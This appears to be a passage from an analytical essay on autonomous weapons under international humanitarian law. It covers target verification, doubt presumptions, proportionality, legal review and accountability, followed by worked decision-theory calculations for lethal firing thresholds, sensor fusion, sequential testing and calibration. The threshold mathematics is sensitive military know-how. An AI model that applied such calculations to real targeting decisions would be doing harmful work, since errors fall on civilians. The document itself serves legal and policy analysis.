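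The ICRC and Sari disagree about when verification has to be complete. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that this person must then be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. Sari objects that nobody can finish verifying at that point, because there is no particular object to verify yet. A person can know that rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object a sensor detects is a launcher or a lorry. Sari also argues that if only people could make the remaining legal determinations, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

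Sari's reading fits the wording of Article 57 better, since the duty concerns "the objectives to be attacked". But it does not make the commander's task much easier, because if the machine is to complete the verification, somebody must have good evidence that it does so reliably where it will be used. The ICRC's approach requires much the same knowledge, and adds pressure to keep the engagement envelope small enough for a person to foresee what might be inside it.

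The requirement to do "everything" feasible to verify a target also limits delegation. Sari argues that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the law requires them to take part, other things being equal. A person can usually do so when the target is a truck that will stay parked for 20 minutes. If only 9 seconds remain to launch a useful defence against a missile, human checking might remove the military value of that defence. Schmitt and Thurnher add that attackers must also use sources outside the weapon. Commanders cannot rely on the weapon's sensors alone if a surveillance drone is available to locate enemy forces first and is not needed more urgently elsewhere.

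### When the attacker is in doubt

If an attacker is still unsure about a person's status after all feasible checks, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian. Article 52 has a narrower presumption, which covers only objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. When in doubt, attackers must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the rule for people as generally accepted customary law, but report disagreement about the rule for objects.

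Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. If the slightest doubt counted, attackers could hardly ever fire. Sari lists the intermediate standards that states have adopted. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even when doubt is slight. Britain's manual gives the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, whereas France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". The United States requires an honest belief held in good faith.

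Only Norway's test resembles a numerical threshold, and programming it literally would be alarming. A weapon could fire at 51% confidence, and if that figure was accurate, 49 of every 100 such attacks would hit an unlawful target.

The law sets no required percentage of certainty, partly because its drafters wanted to leave each armed force free to work out the practical steps of verification for its own organisation and troops. Sari also argues that no fixed figure could be right, because the certainty an attacker needs depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a mistake would create. A ship's crew with a missile coming at it may reasonably fire on evidence that would be far too weak for bombing a parked truck, so any single figure would put either the ship or the truck driver at risk. Human reports, such as a scout's impression, also seldom come with a measured error rate,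 so a commander would often have nothing to compare with a legal percentage.

Lawyers instead ask what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances, with the information reasonably available. Schmitt and Thurnher argue that the presumption applies when the doubt would make such a commander hesitate to attack. The risk to the attacker's own forces, the value of the target and the chance of another opportunity all affect the answer.

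This standard leaves a lot of room for judgement, but it requires evidence about the particular target. At the trial of Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none, so the claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough.

### The American change of 2023

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to reject a presumption of civilian status for people and objects. Its 2015 edition asserted that customary law contained no such presumption, according to *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a post on the West Point law blog Articles of War. The 2015 edition argued that a presumption would require more certainty than "the realities of war" allow. It still barred attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations", according to another Articles of War post.

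Articles of War reports that the Pentagon adopted a presumption of civilian status for both people and objects in July 2023. American attackers must now assume that a person or object is civilian unless they have information that justifies a different conclusion. The Pentagon's announcement referred to "good-faith assessments of the information available at the time".

A lawyer writing for Articles of War objects that the manual does not specify how much certainty overcomes the presumption, even though some doubt "almost always exists in targeting operations". All the military practitioners the lawyer consulted disliked the change. Michael Meier, another contributor to the series, thinks the presumption already matched American practice. The lawyer questions that view in a second Articles of War post.

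The lack of a standard for how much doubt is acceptable matters more when a machine will decide whether to fire, because whoever programs it to fire on a confidence score has to choose the threshold. A human commander can act in good faith without putting a figure on the doubt.

### Setting the doubt level in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people could decide before launch how much doubt should stop a weapon from firing. Software would assign values to what the sensors detect and use them to estimate the probability that a figure is a combatant. That probability would be much lower for a small figure, which might be a child, and higher for a figure firing a weapon. The machine would hold its fire once the doubt reached the set level. To choose that level, the users would ask whether a reasonable attacker with the same information would shoot.

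Developers might permanently fix the level of doubt a weapon accepts, or commanders might adjust it before launch or by radio during a mission, for instance after a report of displaced civilians. A fixed level restricts where anyone may lawfully use the weapon, because a setting that is reasonable in heavy fighting would allow too much doubt in a quiet district. The commander who sends the weapon must therefore understand its settings. The decision also becomes harder to defend the longer it has been since a person last adjusted the level, because the daily movements of people in the area may have changed.

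On this view, people, not the machine, make the legal judgement. They convert it into limits beforehand, and the software checks whether it has reached one of them. Schmitt and Thurnher also see an advantage in a machine that has no need to protect itself. It could wait until someone fired at it, when there would be much less doubt that the person was a lawful target.

The ICRC rejects this approach for human targets. It considers deciding a person's status a judgement about context that "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values". For example, a civilian who steals weapons from an army base to take them to the enemy is directly participating in hostilities, and soldiers may attack the thief for as long as that participation lasts. Attacking a civilian who steals the weapons to sell them for personal gain is unlawful, even though the two thefts could look identical on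 camera.

Sari answers that the presumption governs what must happen when information falls short, but does not specify who must apply it. A machine that holds fire when its confidence that an object is a military target is below a set level treats the doubtful object as civilian, as the rule requires. Whether that level is reasonable is then a question of how well the machine was programmed.

That answer works when the doubt concerns something the machine measures. If a classifier is 99% confident that a shape is a tank, an evidence threshold can handle the remaining 1% of doubt. With the thief, the classifier might be 99% confident that it sees a person carrying rifles, but the score would not measure why the person is carrying them. The weapon could fire with very high confidence when a reasonable soldier would still be in doubt.

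An evidence threshold can therefore implement the presumption for the missile and usually for the radar. It could do so for the truck only if people had first established that no civilians were driving similar vehicles in the area. It would not protect the surrendering soldier unless the score also measured surrender, and there is no agreed set of signs of surrender to measure.

### Weighing the harm to civilians

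An attack on a lawful target can still be unlawful. The rule of proportionality, set out in Articles 51 and 57, forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is judged by what the attacker could reasonably expect. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, an attacker expects five civilian deaths, but the strike unpredictably causes fifteen. The attack is still proportionate if five deaths would not have been excessive.

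Software can help with one side of this comparison, the expected harm to civilians. US forces already estimate civilian casualties from factors such as a weapon's precision and blast, the materials of nearby buildings and the likely number of people inside. Schmitt and Thurnher see no obstacle to programming a similar calculation into an autonomous weapon.

Military advantage is much harder to calculate because it depends on the rest of the war. Destroying a command post matters more while the enemy is fighting effectively than when its forces are close to defeat. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest setting a limit on civilian deaths in advance, and consider one death per enemy tank generally reasonable in intense fighting. If the fighting became less intense, the commander would either lower the limit or stop using the weapon. They expect later systems could adjust the limit themselves, for example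 by raising it for a concentration of tanks.

A limit of this kind works only if the machine can detect the civilians. The Harpy looks for radar signals, which don't show whether a family lives beside the antenna. The ICRC points out that attackers must also count foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging infrastructure that civilians need. Sensors aimed at a power station would not show the patients in a hospital that depends on it.

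Sari argues that nobody can complete this comparison before the weapon has selected a particular target, and considers three ways to deal with that. The weapon could send its data back to a person, which would slow the attack. It could make the comparison itself, but nearly everyone agrees that current AI cannot do this well enough. Or its programmers could make it break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. The last option needs the least capable software but would rule out many attacks that the law allows. The ICRC would go further and keep autonomous weapons out of any place where civilians or civilian objects are present.

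Attackers must also choose the weapon that will do the least harm to civilians, if feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher consider this rule the key to the controversy over autonomous weapons. If a human-controlled weapon would cause less harm with the same chance of success and no significant extra risk to its operator, using the autonomous one is illegal. But in some conditions the autonomous weapon might better distinguish military targets from civilians, and they argue that a general ban would then put more civilians in danger.

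The ICRC also concludes from the same rule that an attacker cannot excuse the lack of human intervention by saying the chosen weapon was too fast for it, if a slower weapon was feasible and would have reduced the harm.

### Calling off the attack

Under Article 57, attackers must also stop or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they have the wrong kind of target or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. For this reason, the ICRC considers instructions issued in advance insufficient as precautions on their own. An advance control directive of the kind Devitt proposes could not meet this duty by itself, because somebody also has to be able to learn that the facts have changed.

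Sensor data can reveal some changes at a target but miss others. The Harpy aborts its attack if the radar stops transmitting before impact, for example because the crew has switched it off. But the Harpy would continue if a bus full of civilians stopped next to the radar while it was still transmitting. More can also change during the two and a half hours that a Harpy can search than during the last seconds of a missile's flight.

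If users cannot supervise a weapon and deactivate it in time, the ICRC wants the weapon to have a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it, with a backup that switches it off.

A commander who argues that nothing "became apparent" because nobody was watching would have a weak defence if they could have chosen a weapon with a working link. The ICRC thinks the duty to choose the less harmful weapon may require that choice. The defence would be stronger if every available weapon would have lost contact, but the commander would still have to justify attacking at all.

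### Reviewing the weapon

Article 36 requires states that are party to the Protocol to consider many of these problems long before an attack. When they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, they must determine whether international law would forbid using it in some or all circumstances. Schmitt and Thurnher believe that custom obliges other states to review new weapons too, but only before using them. Those states arguably need not review the tactics for using them. The United States goes further as a matter of policy and reviews an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before fielding.

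Reviewers assess the weapon in its normal or expected use. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a specific military objective, or if nobody can limit its effects as the law requires. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an anti-personnel system for cities, which would fail the review unless it could tell civilians from combatants. A system that couldn't do this might still pass if its makers intended it for places without civilians, but its users would need a way to confine it to those places and probably to limit how long it operated.

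The ICRC would also reject any system whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain, because using it would amount to firing blind. It is particularly concerned about weapons that continue learning during an attack.

A reviewer cannot tell from a figure such as "95% confidence" whether a weapon is lawful. The reviewer first needs to know what the figure measures, because the probability that an object is a certain model of truck is different from the probability that it is a lawful target. The developers should also explain which visible features stand in for the legal category, and how darkness, bad weather or enemy deception would affect those features. Finally, the reviewer needs to know what the weapon does when its confidence is below the threshold for attack, since a drone that keeps searching will have many more opportunities to make a mistake than one that flies home.

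If commanders can adjust the confidence threshold at which a weapon fires, reviewing only the factory setting is not enough. The approval needs to cover the lowest threshold anyone could set, or prohibit settings below a stated minimum. The ICRC considers a new review necessary whenever a modification affects how the weapon selects or engages targets, including a change that results from machine learning. Frequent software updates could therefore require many reviews.

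An attack with an approved weapon can still be unlawful. A state might lawfully approve a system for finding tanks in empty desert, and a commander might then send it to a farming district full of tractors. The approval would be no defence if the commander had good reason to expect the tractors to trigger the system.

### Who answers for a wrong engagement

The June 2026 draft of the UN expert group's text, which Sari cites, provides that "responsibility cannot be transferred to machines". People and states therefore remain responsible, though not all for the same things.

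The state has the broadest responsibility. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation if they violate the rules. A victim's government has to show a violation, but it does not need to prove that any individual committed a crime. A mistaken attack is not always a violation. If the attackers took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake, the state may owe nothing under these rules.

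A commander is responsible for the decision to use the weapon in a particular place with particular settings. Schmitt and Thurnher would find a violation if someone approved an insufficiently precise system for use in a city when excessive civilian harm was reasonably likely. Criminal guilt requires more, because the Protocol treats attacks on civilians as grave breaches only when the attackers act "wilfully", and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. A commander who was merely careless about a classifier's weaknesses might face military discipline without being a war criminal.

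An operator's responsibility depends on how much choice the operator had. Britain's manual places the duty to take precautions on anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to individual soldiers. An operator who sees a school bus on the screen and has 30 seconds to press stop clearly has some discretion, while one who has 2 seconds and no picture has hardly any. Superior orders do not always excuse an operator, because soldiers must refuse a manifestly unlawful order.

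The Protocol's duties do not apply to manufacturers. Victims or injured soldiers may find it difficult to sue a manufacturer under national law. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor had disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that concealed bad test results could not use this defence.

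An engineer who chooses a fixed threshold years before a war decides how much doubt is acceptable when the weapon attacks, but is not obviously among the people who "plan or decide upon an attack". The commander who later uses the weapon may never have seen the figure. A state could address this by requiring a named officer to approve the threshold for each type of mission, and by requiring commanders to know the threshold before they activate the weapon.

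## Working out how much evidence is enough

The law of war sets no percentage, so an officer who must approve a firing threshold needs another way to choose it. The officer can use decision theory to calculate the threshold by comparing how bad it would be to fire wrongly with how bad it would be to wrongly hold fire. The calculation is short, but it depends on estimates that people have to make and can easily get wrong.

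### From two costs to one threshold

Suppose a ship's radar is tracking an object, and p is the probability that the object is hostile. If the machine fires at a harmless object, the result is a wrong engagement, with cost W. If it holds fire against a hostile one, the result is a missed threat, with cost M. Firing then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × W, and holding fire has an expected cost of p × M. Firing is the better choice when

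p × M > (1 − p) × W

which rearranges to

p > W ÷ (W + M)

Only the ratio of W to M matters, so neither needs a unit. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches Norway's "more likely than not" test. If a wrong engagement is 9 times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold is 90%. At 99 times it is 99%, and at 999 times it is 99.9%.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the formula above with B in place of M and H in place of W.

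M is a net figure because it counts only the loss that firing would prevent. If the ship's interceptor stops 70% of missiles, M falls to 70% of its former value, and a threshold of 99% rises to about 99.3%.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the harm. A naval team could make this mistake if it didn't define p precisely. Suppose half of all enemy missiles would miss the ship anyway. M should be half the damage of a hit if p is the probability that the object is a missile, but the full damage if p is the probability that the object will hit the ship. A team that allowed for the misses in both p and M would hold fire too often.

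### What an alarm is worth

Suppose people have set W at 99 times M, so the machine may fire only if a track is more than 99% likely to be hostile. The sensor raises an alarm for 99% of hostile tracks and 1% of harmless ones. The probability that a track with an alarm is hostile depends on these rates and on how common hostile tracks are, so it is not necessarily 99%.

If 1 track in 1,000 is hostile, 100,000 tracks include 100 hostile ones and 99,900 harmless ones. A sensor that flags 99% of the hostile tracks and 1% of the harmless ones raises 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only about 9% of its 1,098 alarms are real.

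Suppose a second sensor, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, checks the flagged tracks. It raises an alarm for 98 of the 99 hostile tracks and 10 of the 999 harmless ones, so a track with two alarms is about 91% likely to be hostile. If a third such sensor checks the tracks with two alarms, it flags an average of 97 hostile tracks and 0.1 harmless ones. A track with three alarms is therefore about 99.9% likely to be hostile, and the machine may fire.

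If only 1 track in 10,000 is hostile, three alarms make it about 98.98% likely that a track is hostile. That is too low, so the machine must hold fire. The probability is lower than before because there are ten times as many harmless tracks for each hostile one, although the sensors are just as accurate.

| Alarms on one track | 1 in 1,000 hostile, independent alarms | 1 in 10,000 hostile, independent alarms | 1 in 1,000 hostile, later alarms repeat the first |
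|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| Two | 91% | 49.5% | 9% |
| Three | 99.9% | 98.98% | 9% |

The calculation is quicker with odds. An alarm is 99 times as likely from a hostile track as from a harmless one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds that the track is hostile by 99. Starting odds of 1 to 999 become about 1 to 10 after one alarm, about 10 to 1 after two, and 971 to 1 after three. The 99% threshold equals odds of 99 to 1, so the third alarm crosses it.

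Adding up the mistakes over all 100,000 tracks shows how much the choice of rule matters.

| Rule | Wrong engagements | Missed threats | Total cost, in missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire on one alarm | 999 | 1 | 98,902 |
| Fire on two | 10 | 2 | 991 |
| Fire on three | 0.1 | 3 | 13 |
| Never fire | 0 | 100 | 100 |

With harms weighted this way, a weapon that fires on two alarms does about ten times as much harm as one that never fires, even though most of its targets are hostile.

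Proportions like these occur in real wars. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board (2005) put the friendly-to-enemy ratio at 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, the chance of a real missile would be about 2% after one alarm from the example's sensor and about 71% after two independent alarms.

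The Defense Science Board noted that about 60 Patriot units had millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even very improbable failures could lead to friendly fire. A threshold limits the risk in each engagement, but the total risk also depends on how often the machine decides. If a weapon wrongly attacks one harmless track in a million, it will attack about five of every 5 million harmless tracks it assesses.

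Commanders can change the proportion of hostile tracks by changing the engagement envelope. If closing an air corridor removes nine-tenths of the harmless traffic, the proportion rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and three alarms are enough again. But nobody knows the proportion exactly, and it can change overnight. An estimate from the worst night of a missile campaign would be far too high a week after the attacks stopped, and a machine using it would fire on too little evidence.

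### When alarms repeat each other

The second and third alarms may come from the same radar looking at the same object. If an airliner's descent resembled a missile's path at the first look, it will probably resemble one at the second. In the extreme case, the radar flags the same 1,098 tracks every time. Only 99 of them are hostile, so the probability that a flagged track is hostile stays at 9%. Software that multiplied the odds by 99 for each new alarm would report 99.9% after the third.

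Even a modest overlap between the sensors' errors makes a second alarm much weaker evidence. Suppose that when the first sensor is wrong about a harmless track, the second is also wrong 10% of the time instead of 1%. The tracks that set off both alarms then include about 98 hostile ones and 100 harmless ones, so the probability that such a track is hostile is about 50%, not 91%.

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) suggest that two observers' information may be independent if it comes from different physical properties, such as an object's appearance and its electromagnetic signature. Using different properties helps, but different hardware can still share a cause of error. Two classifiers might have learned from the same mislabelled pictures, for example, or a decoy might imitate both the shape and the radio emissions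 of a launcher.

Testers therefore need to measure how often the second source is wrong when the first is wrong, which can't be worked out from the second source's overall error rate. They also need to check that the second source will be available. In Iraq it often wasn't, because the links between air defence systems were poor. The Defense Science Board concluded that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

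### Waiting for more data

A machine can take another reading before it decides whether to fire or give up. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out when to stop collecting data, after a US Navy captain complained about trials of new projectiles. The standard method fixed the number of rounds in advance, so a trial continued even if the better design was obvious much sooner.

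Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, proposed collecting readings until the total evidence is strong enough to decide. The test keeps a running score of how many times more probable the readings would be if the track were hostile than if it were harmless. The machine treats the track as hostile if the score reaches an upper boundary, dismisses it if the score falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading.

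People set the boundaries by choosing α, the acceptable chance of firing at a harmless track, and β, the acceptable chance of dismissing a hostile one. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)* (2026) gives Wald's formulas for the boundaries as logarithms. Without the logarithms, the upper boundary is (1 − β) ÷ α and the lower one is β ÷ (1 − α).

In the example, each alarm multiplies the score by 99 and each silent reading divides it by 99. The score must reach 98,901, corresponding to an α of about 1 in 100,000, to turn starting odds of 1 to 999 into 99 to 1. Two alarms give a score of 9,801 and three give 970,299, so the machine fires once it has three more alarms than silent readings. Suppose it dismisses a track once it has two more silent readings than alarms.

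The sequential test misses far fewer hostile tracks than a fixed rule of taking three readings and firing only if all three are alarms. Under the fixed rule, a single silent reading prevents the attack, so the machine misses about 3 hostile tracks in 100. The sequential test misses about 1 in 9,800, because later readings can outweigh a bad one. Both rules attack about one harmless track in a million. The sequential test needs an average of about 3.1 readings for a hostile track and 2.0 for a harmless one.

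Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer readings on average than the sequential test. But some runs of the test are long, and a ship under attack may not have time to finish one.

The real error rates can also differ from the chosen ones. In the example, α was 1 in 100,000, but the third alarm carries the score far past the boundary, so the real rate is about ten times lower. *SPRT-z*, which concerns online experiments, reports a similar gap in simulations, where its designers had to set the error rate at 7.7% to get a real rate of 5%. If the readings share errors, the real rate can instead be higher than the chosen one.

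*Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines a test designed only to reach a conclusion by a fixed time. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the best such test never reaches a positive conclusion before the deadline, because later data could always reverse it. This gives some statistical support to Gubrud and Altmann's necessity rule, but it doesn't account for the captain's wish to keep time for a second shot.

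If time runs out after two alarms, the probability is 91%, which lies between the boundaries, and the machine should still hold fire because of the relative harm of the two possible errors. A shortage of time removes the option of waiting but does not by itself make a wrong engagement less harmful. While waiting for another independent reading would do little harm, the machine should wait even at 99.9% after three alarms, because a fourth would nearly eliminate the remaining risk. As the deadline approaches, the probability needed for firing falls towards 99%, but it should not fall below that.

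### Asking a person

The machine can also refer the decision to a person. The usual rule for when to do so comes from C.-K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters and could decline to guess. In its simplest form, every mistake carries a penalty of 1 and declining carries a penalty of c. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets it out, the machine answers yes if the probability is above 1 − c, answers no if it is below c, and otherwise declines.

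For a weapon, firing wrongly is worse than missing a threat, so the range of probabilities in which the machine should ask extends much closer to 100% than to 0%. If a missed threat counts as a loss of 1 (M), a wrongful firing as 99 (W) and asking as 0.2, then holding fire has an expected loss of p, the probability of a threat, and firing has an expected loss of 99 × (1 − p). The machine should ask when both of these exceed 0.2, which is when p is between 20% and about 99.8%. In the running example, it holds after one alarm at 9%, asks after two at 91%, and fires after three at 99.9%.

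The cost of asking varies from case to case, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. The cost is almost zero for a parked truck, so the machine should ask about nearly every such candidate. For a missile that will arrive before anyone can answer, the cost of asking is as high as the cost of missing the threat. The range in which the machine should ask shrinks as the cost rises and disappears when the cost reaches 0.99, at which point the machine either fires or holds according to the original 99% threshold.

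This calculation assumes that the person answers correctly. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its own rule for robots, which assigns a fixed penalty to handing over a decision and leaves out failures by whoever takes it. For a weapon, the penalty for asking should include the chance that the person is wrong. If the person approves whatever the machine proposes, asking should carry the same penalty as firing without asking, plus a penalty for the delay.

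To estimate how much a person contributes, Douer and Meyer modelled a weapon that classifies objects while a human makes the final decision. They assumed that the human is rational and has some independent information. When the machine was more than twice as good as the human at telling targets from other objects, the human's contribution to the decision to fire was below 20%. When the machine was three times as good, the contribution was close to zero. These results come from a mathematical model rather than an experiment with soldiers, but they support referring decisions only to people who know something the machine does not.

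The operator and the machine may disagree about whether a target is protected. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) sets out the possible outcomes for a weapon that attacks only if neither identifies the target as protected. Such a weapon attacks a protected person or object only if both make the mistake, but a legitimate target escapes if either wrongly identifies it as protected. This arrangement suits a high ratio of W to M, and would suit a ship facing a real missile much less well.

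*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) argues that Chow's rule is optimal only if the machine knows the exact probabilities, which is impossible in practice. But the machine often needs to know only whether a probability is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, it makes no difference whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. If the threshold is 99.8%, an error of one percentage point could change the decision, so the accuracy of the machine's stated probabilities matters most at the highest thresholds.

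### The limits of a single ratio

Using a single figure for W assumes that all wrong engagements are equally bad. Suppose a missed missile would kill 20 people, and that of every 100 harmless tracks, 1 is an airliner carrying 200 people and 99 are unmanned drones. If only lives count, engaging a harmless track would kill 2 people on average, and the threshold would be about 9%. But the objects that trigger false alarms may not be typical. If half of them are airliners, the average is 100 deaths and the threshold is about 83%. W should therefore be based on the harmless objects that the machine is likely to mistake for targets.

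M varies too. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) express an attack decision in much the same form as the cost-ratio rule. They compare the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, with the value of the unintended harm, multiplied by its probability. They divide the probability of success into three parts: that the target is what the attackers think it is, that the attack destroys it, and that its destruction has the effect they want. Killing an insurgent commander might disrupt a group for months, or a deputy might take over quickly. In the second case, M is lower and the attackers should demand more certainty.

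Reversibility also affects the harm done by wrongly acting and by wrongly waiting. Nobody can undo a strike, but a ship that holds fire can reconsider a second later if the missile is still far enough away. Waking the crew is easier to reverse. Doing so for a false alarm does little harm, perhaps a nineteenth of the harm of failing to wake them for a real attack. The threshold for waking them would then be a 5% probability of attack, so a single alarm that put the probability at 9% would be enough. A machine that performs several actions therefore needs several thresholds.

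Some harms are hard to put on any common scale. A mistaken engagement might bring a neutral country into the war or turn a town against the force meant to protect it. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, some delegates objected that the proportionality rule compared values with no shared measure. Schmitt and Schauss accept that nobody can express the value of an attack's effect mathematically. They offer their formulas as a way of thinking about uncertainty and warn against applying them mechanically.

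In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012), the legal scholar Adil Haque makes a more basic objection to balancing harms, which is that it ignores the moral difference between killing and letting die. If M is four times W, the threshold is 20%, so a soldier could deliberately shoot somebody who was probably a civilian. Haque would forbid an attack unless the soldier reasonably believes that the person is a combatant. Above that minimum, the certainty required would rise or fall with the harm a mistake would cause, but killing would still count as worse than failing to prevent a death.

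*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019) replies that the minimum should depend on the evidence, since relying on a soldier's beliefs causes problems of its own. It proposes a preponderance of the evidence as the minimum and argues that giving extra weight to killing above that level counts the same consideration twice. Schmitt and Schauss also reject Haque's approach, but because it brings moral philosophy into a body of law already built on balancing military necessity against humanity.

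A weapon's designers could easily include such a minimum. The machine would fire only if p exceeded both W ÷ (W + M) and a fixed floor, so a large M could never push the threshold below the floor. There is a good case for giving machines a floor even if Haque is wrong about the morality, because estimates of M are likely to be highest when a commander is frightened, and a floor limits the damage an exaggerated estimate can do.

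### Who should choose the ratio

The ratio is a judgement about how much worse one kind of harm is than another, and sensor data cannot supply it. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* makes the same point about robots in general. The people using the system must set the penalties for errors and referrals, because the method does not estimate them. In the paper, raising the penalty for an error from half to 20 times the penalty for a referral changed the best setting from accepting every prediction to referring many of them.

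In practice the choice can fall to whoever writes the software. Douer and Meyer note that the threshold is programmed into the machine and may reflect the values of its designers, its operators or the organisation that deploys it, which can differ. In one of their calculations, the machine was three times as good as the operator at spotting targets. The operator contributed less than 10% to the outcome when the two used similar firing criteria, but between 40% and 50% when the criteria differed more than tenfold. A rational operator relies less on a machine set to different priorities, even if it detects targets better, so much of the machine's advantage can be lost if the operator does not share the ratio it uses.

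*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) describes how the machine could derive its own weights by running simulated scenarios with different levels of protection for its own forces and different levels of proportionality. It would then use those weights to decide whether to fire. Simulations can show what happens under a given ratio, but they cannot establish how much worse it is to kill a bystander than to lose a vehicle, so the weights would still rest on a value judgement by whoever designed the method.

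The same paper's imaginary rules of engagement require a classifier with at least 88% overall accuracy. Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for a cost ratio because it counts false alarms and missed detections equally. In the running example, a sensor that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

Each group also has a weakness. Designers are far from the war and may never learn where the weapon is used. Operators and captains know the situation, but their own lives are part of M. Ministers and senior commanders have the authority to decide how much risk to accept for other people, but can't foresee every engagement. The government could reasonably set a minimum ratio for each class of target, which commanders could raise but not lower. Engineers would then convert the ratio into a threshold and show how they did so.

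The law professor Geoffrey Corn has proposed something similar for human attackers. As Schmitt and Schauss describe it, his proposal borrows standards of proof from American law and requires more information as the target becomes less obviously military. An attacker would need reasonable suspicion to strike enemy troops and equipment, probable cause to strike objects that civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence to strike civilians taking part in the fighting. To strike unconventional targets away from active hostilities, the attacker would need something like clear and convincing proof. A government could assign a minimum ratio to each standard.

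There are two obvious objections to writing the ratio down. An enemy who learned it could work out how much ambiguity would keep the weapon from firing, and a document that weighs civilian deaths against military losses would look terrible in court or in a newspaper. Classifying the document deals with the first objection. The second is partly a reason to write the ratio down, because officials should probably reconsider a figure they would be ashamed to defend.

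If the ratio is written down and the proportion of hostile tracks falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, engineers can calculate how much more evidence the machine needs without reopening the argument about values. An investigator can also check whether a wrong engagement came from a bad ratio or a faulty sensor. For this to work, the record must also include the assumed proportion of hostile tracks, the evidence that the sensors err independently, the penalty assigned to asking a person, and the name of whoever approved these figures.

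### Whether a number gives false precision

Critics can fairly say that nobody knows whether a wrong engagement is 99 times as bad as a missed threat, or 60 times, or 300. Writing "99%" makes a guess look like a measurement. It may also discourage people from questioning the decision, particularly when a display shows the figure to a tired operator with a few seconds to act.

Any rule for firing implies something about how bad a missed threat is relative to a wrong engagement, even if nobody has chosen a ratio. In the example, a weapon that fires on a single alarm attacks about ten harmless tracks for each hostile one, so its users are acting as though a missed threat were at least ten times as bad as a wrong engagement. A captain who would hold fire when a track is 91% likely to be hostile is treating a wrong engagement as at least ten times as bad as a missed threat. These judgements are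 harder to notice when the documents leave the ratio out.

This reply is sound, but it doesn't prove that the implied ratio is right or that anybody would endorse it. It also doesn't account well for absolute prohibitions. People who would never let a machine select a human target would exclude such targets from the envelope before any calculation began. A very large W doesn't represent their view, because no value of M would change their minds.

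Planners can avoid much of the false precision by using a range. If they agree only that W is between 50 and 200 times M, the threshold lies between about 98.0% and 99.5%. Two independent alarms give 91%, which is too low anywhere in that range, and three give 99.9%, which is always enough, so the planners need not settle the exact ratio in either case. The ratio matters only when 1 track in 10,000 is hostile and three alarms give 98.98%, which is enough if W is 90 times M but not if it is 99 times. Nobody can estimate the proportion of hostile tracks closely enough to rely on a margin that small. If there is time, the machine should take another reading or ask a person.

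## Testing whether the machine's confidence can be trusted

A 99% confidence threshold is not a safeguard if the machine reports 99.9% confidence for tracks that are hostile only 95% of the time. Testers therefore check calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) gives the typical illustration that about 60% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.6 should be correct.

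### Comparing stated confidence with results

To measure calibration, testers run the software on cases whose answers they already know. They group the software's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the proportion of answers in that group that were correct.

| Average stated confidence that a track is hostile | Tracks | Actually hostile | Stated confidence is |
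|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 62% | 2 points too low |
| 80% | 2,000 | 78% | 2 points too high |
| 95% | 3,000 | 92% | 3 points too high |
| 99.5% | 4,000 | 97.5% | 2 points too high |

Researchers often reduce such a table to the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of tracks in each group. Here it is 2.3 percentage points, which sounds harmless.

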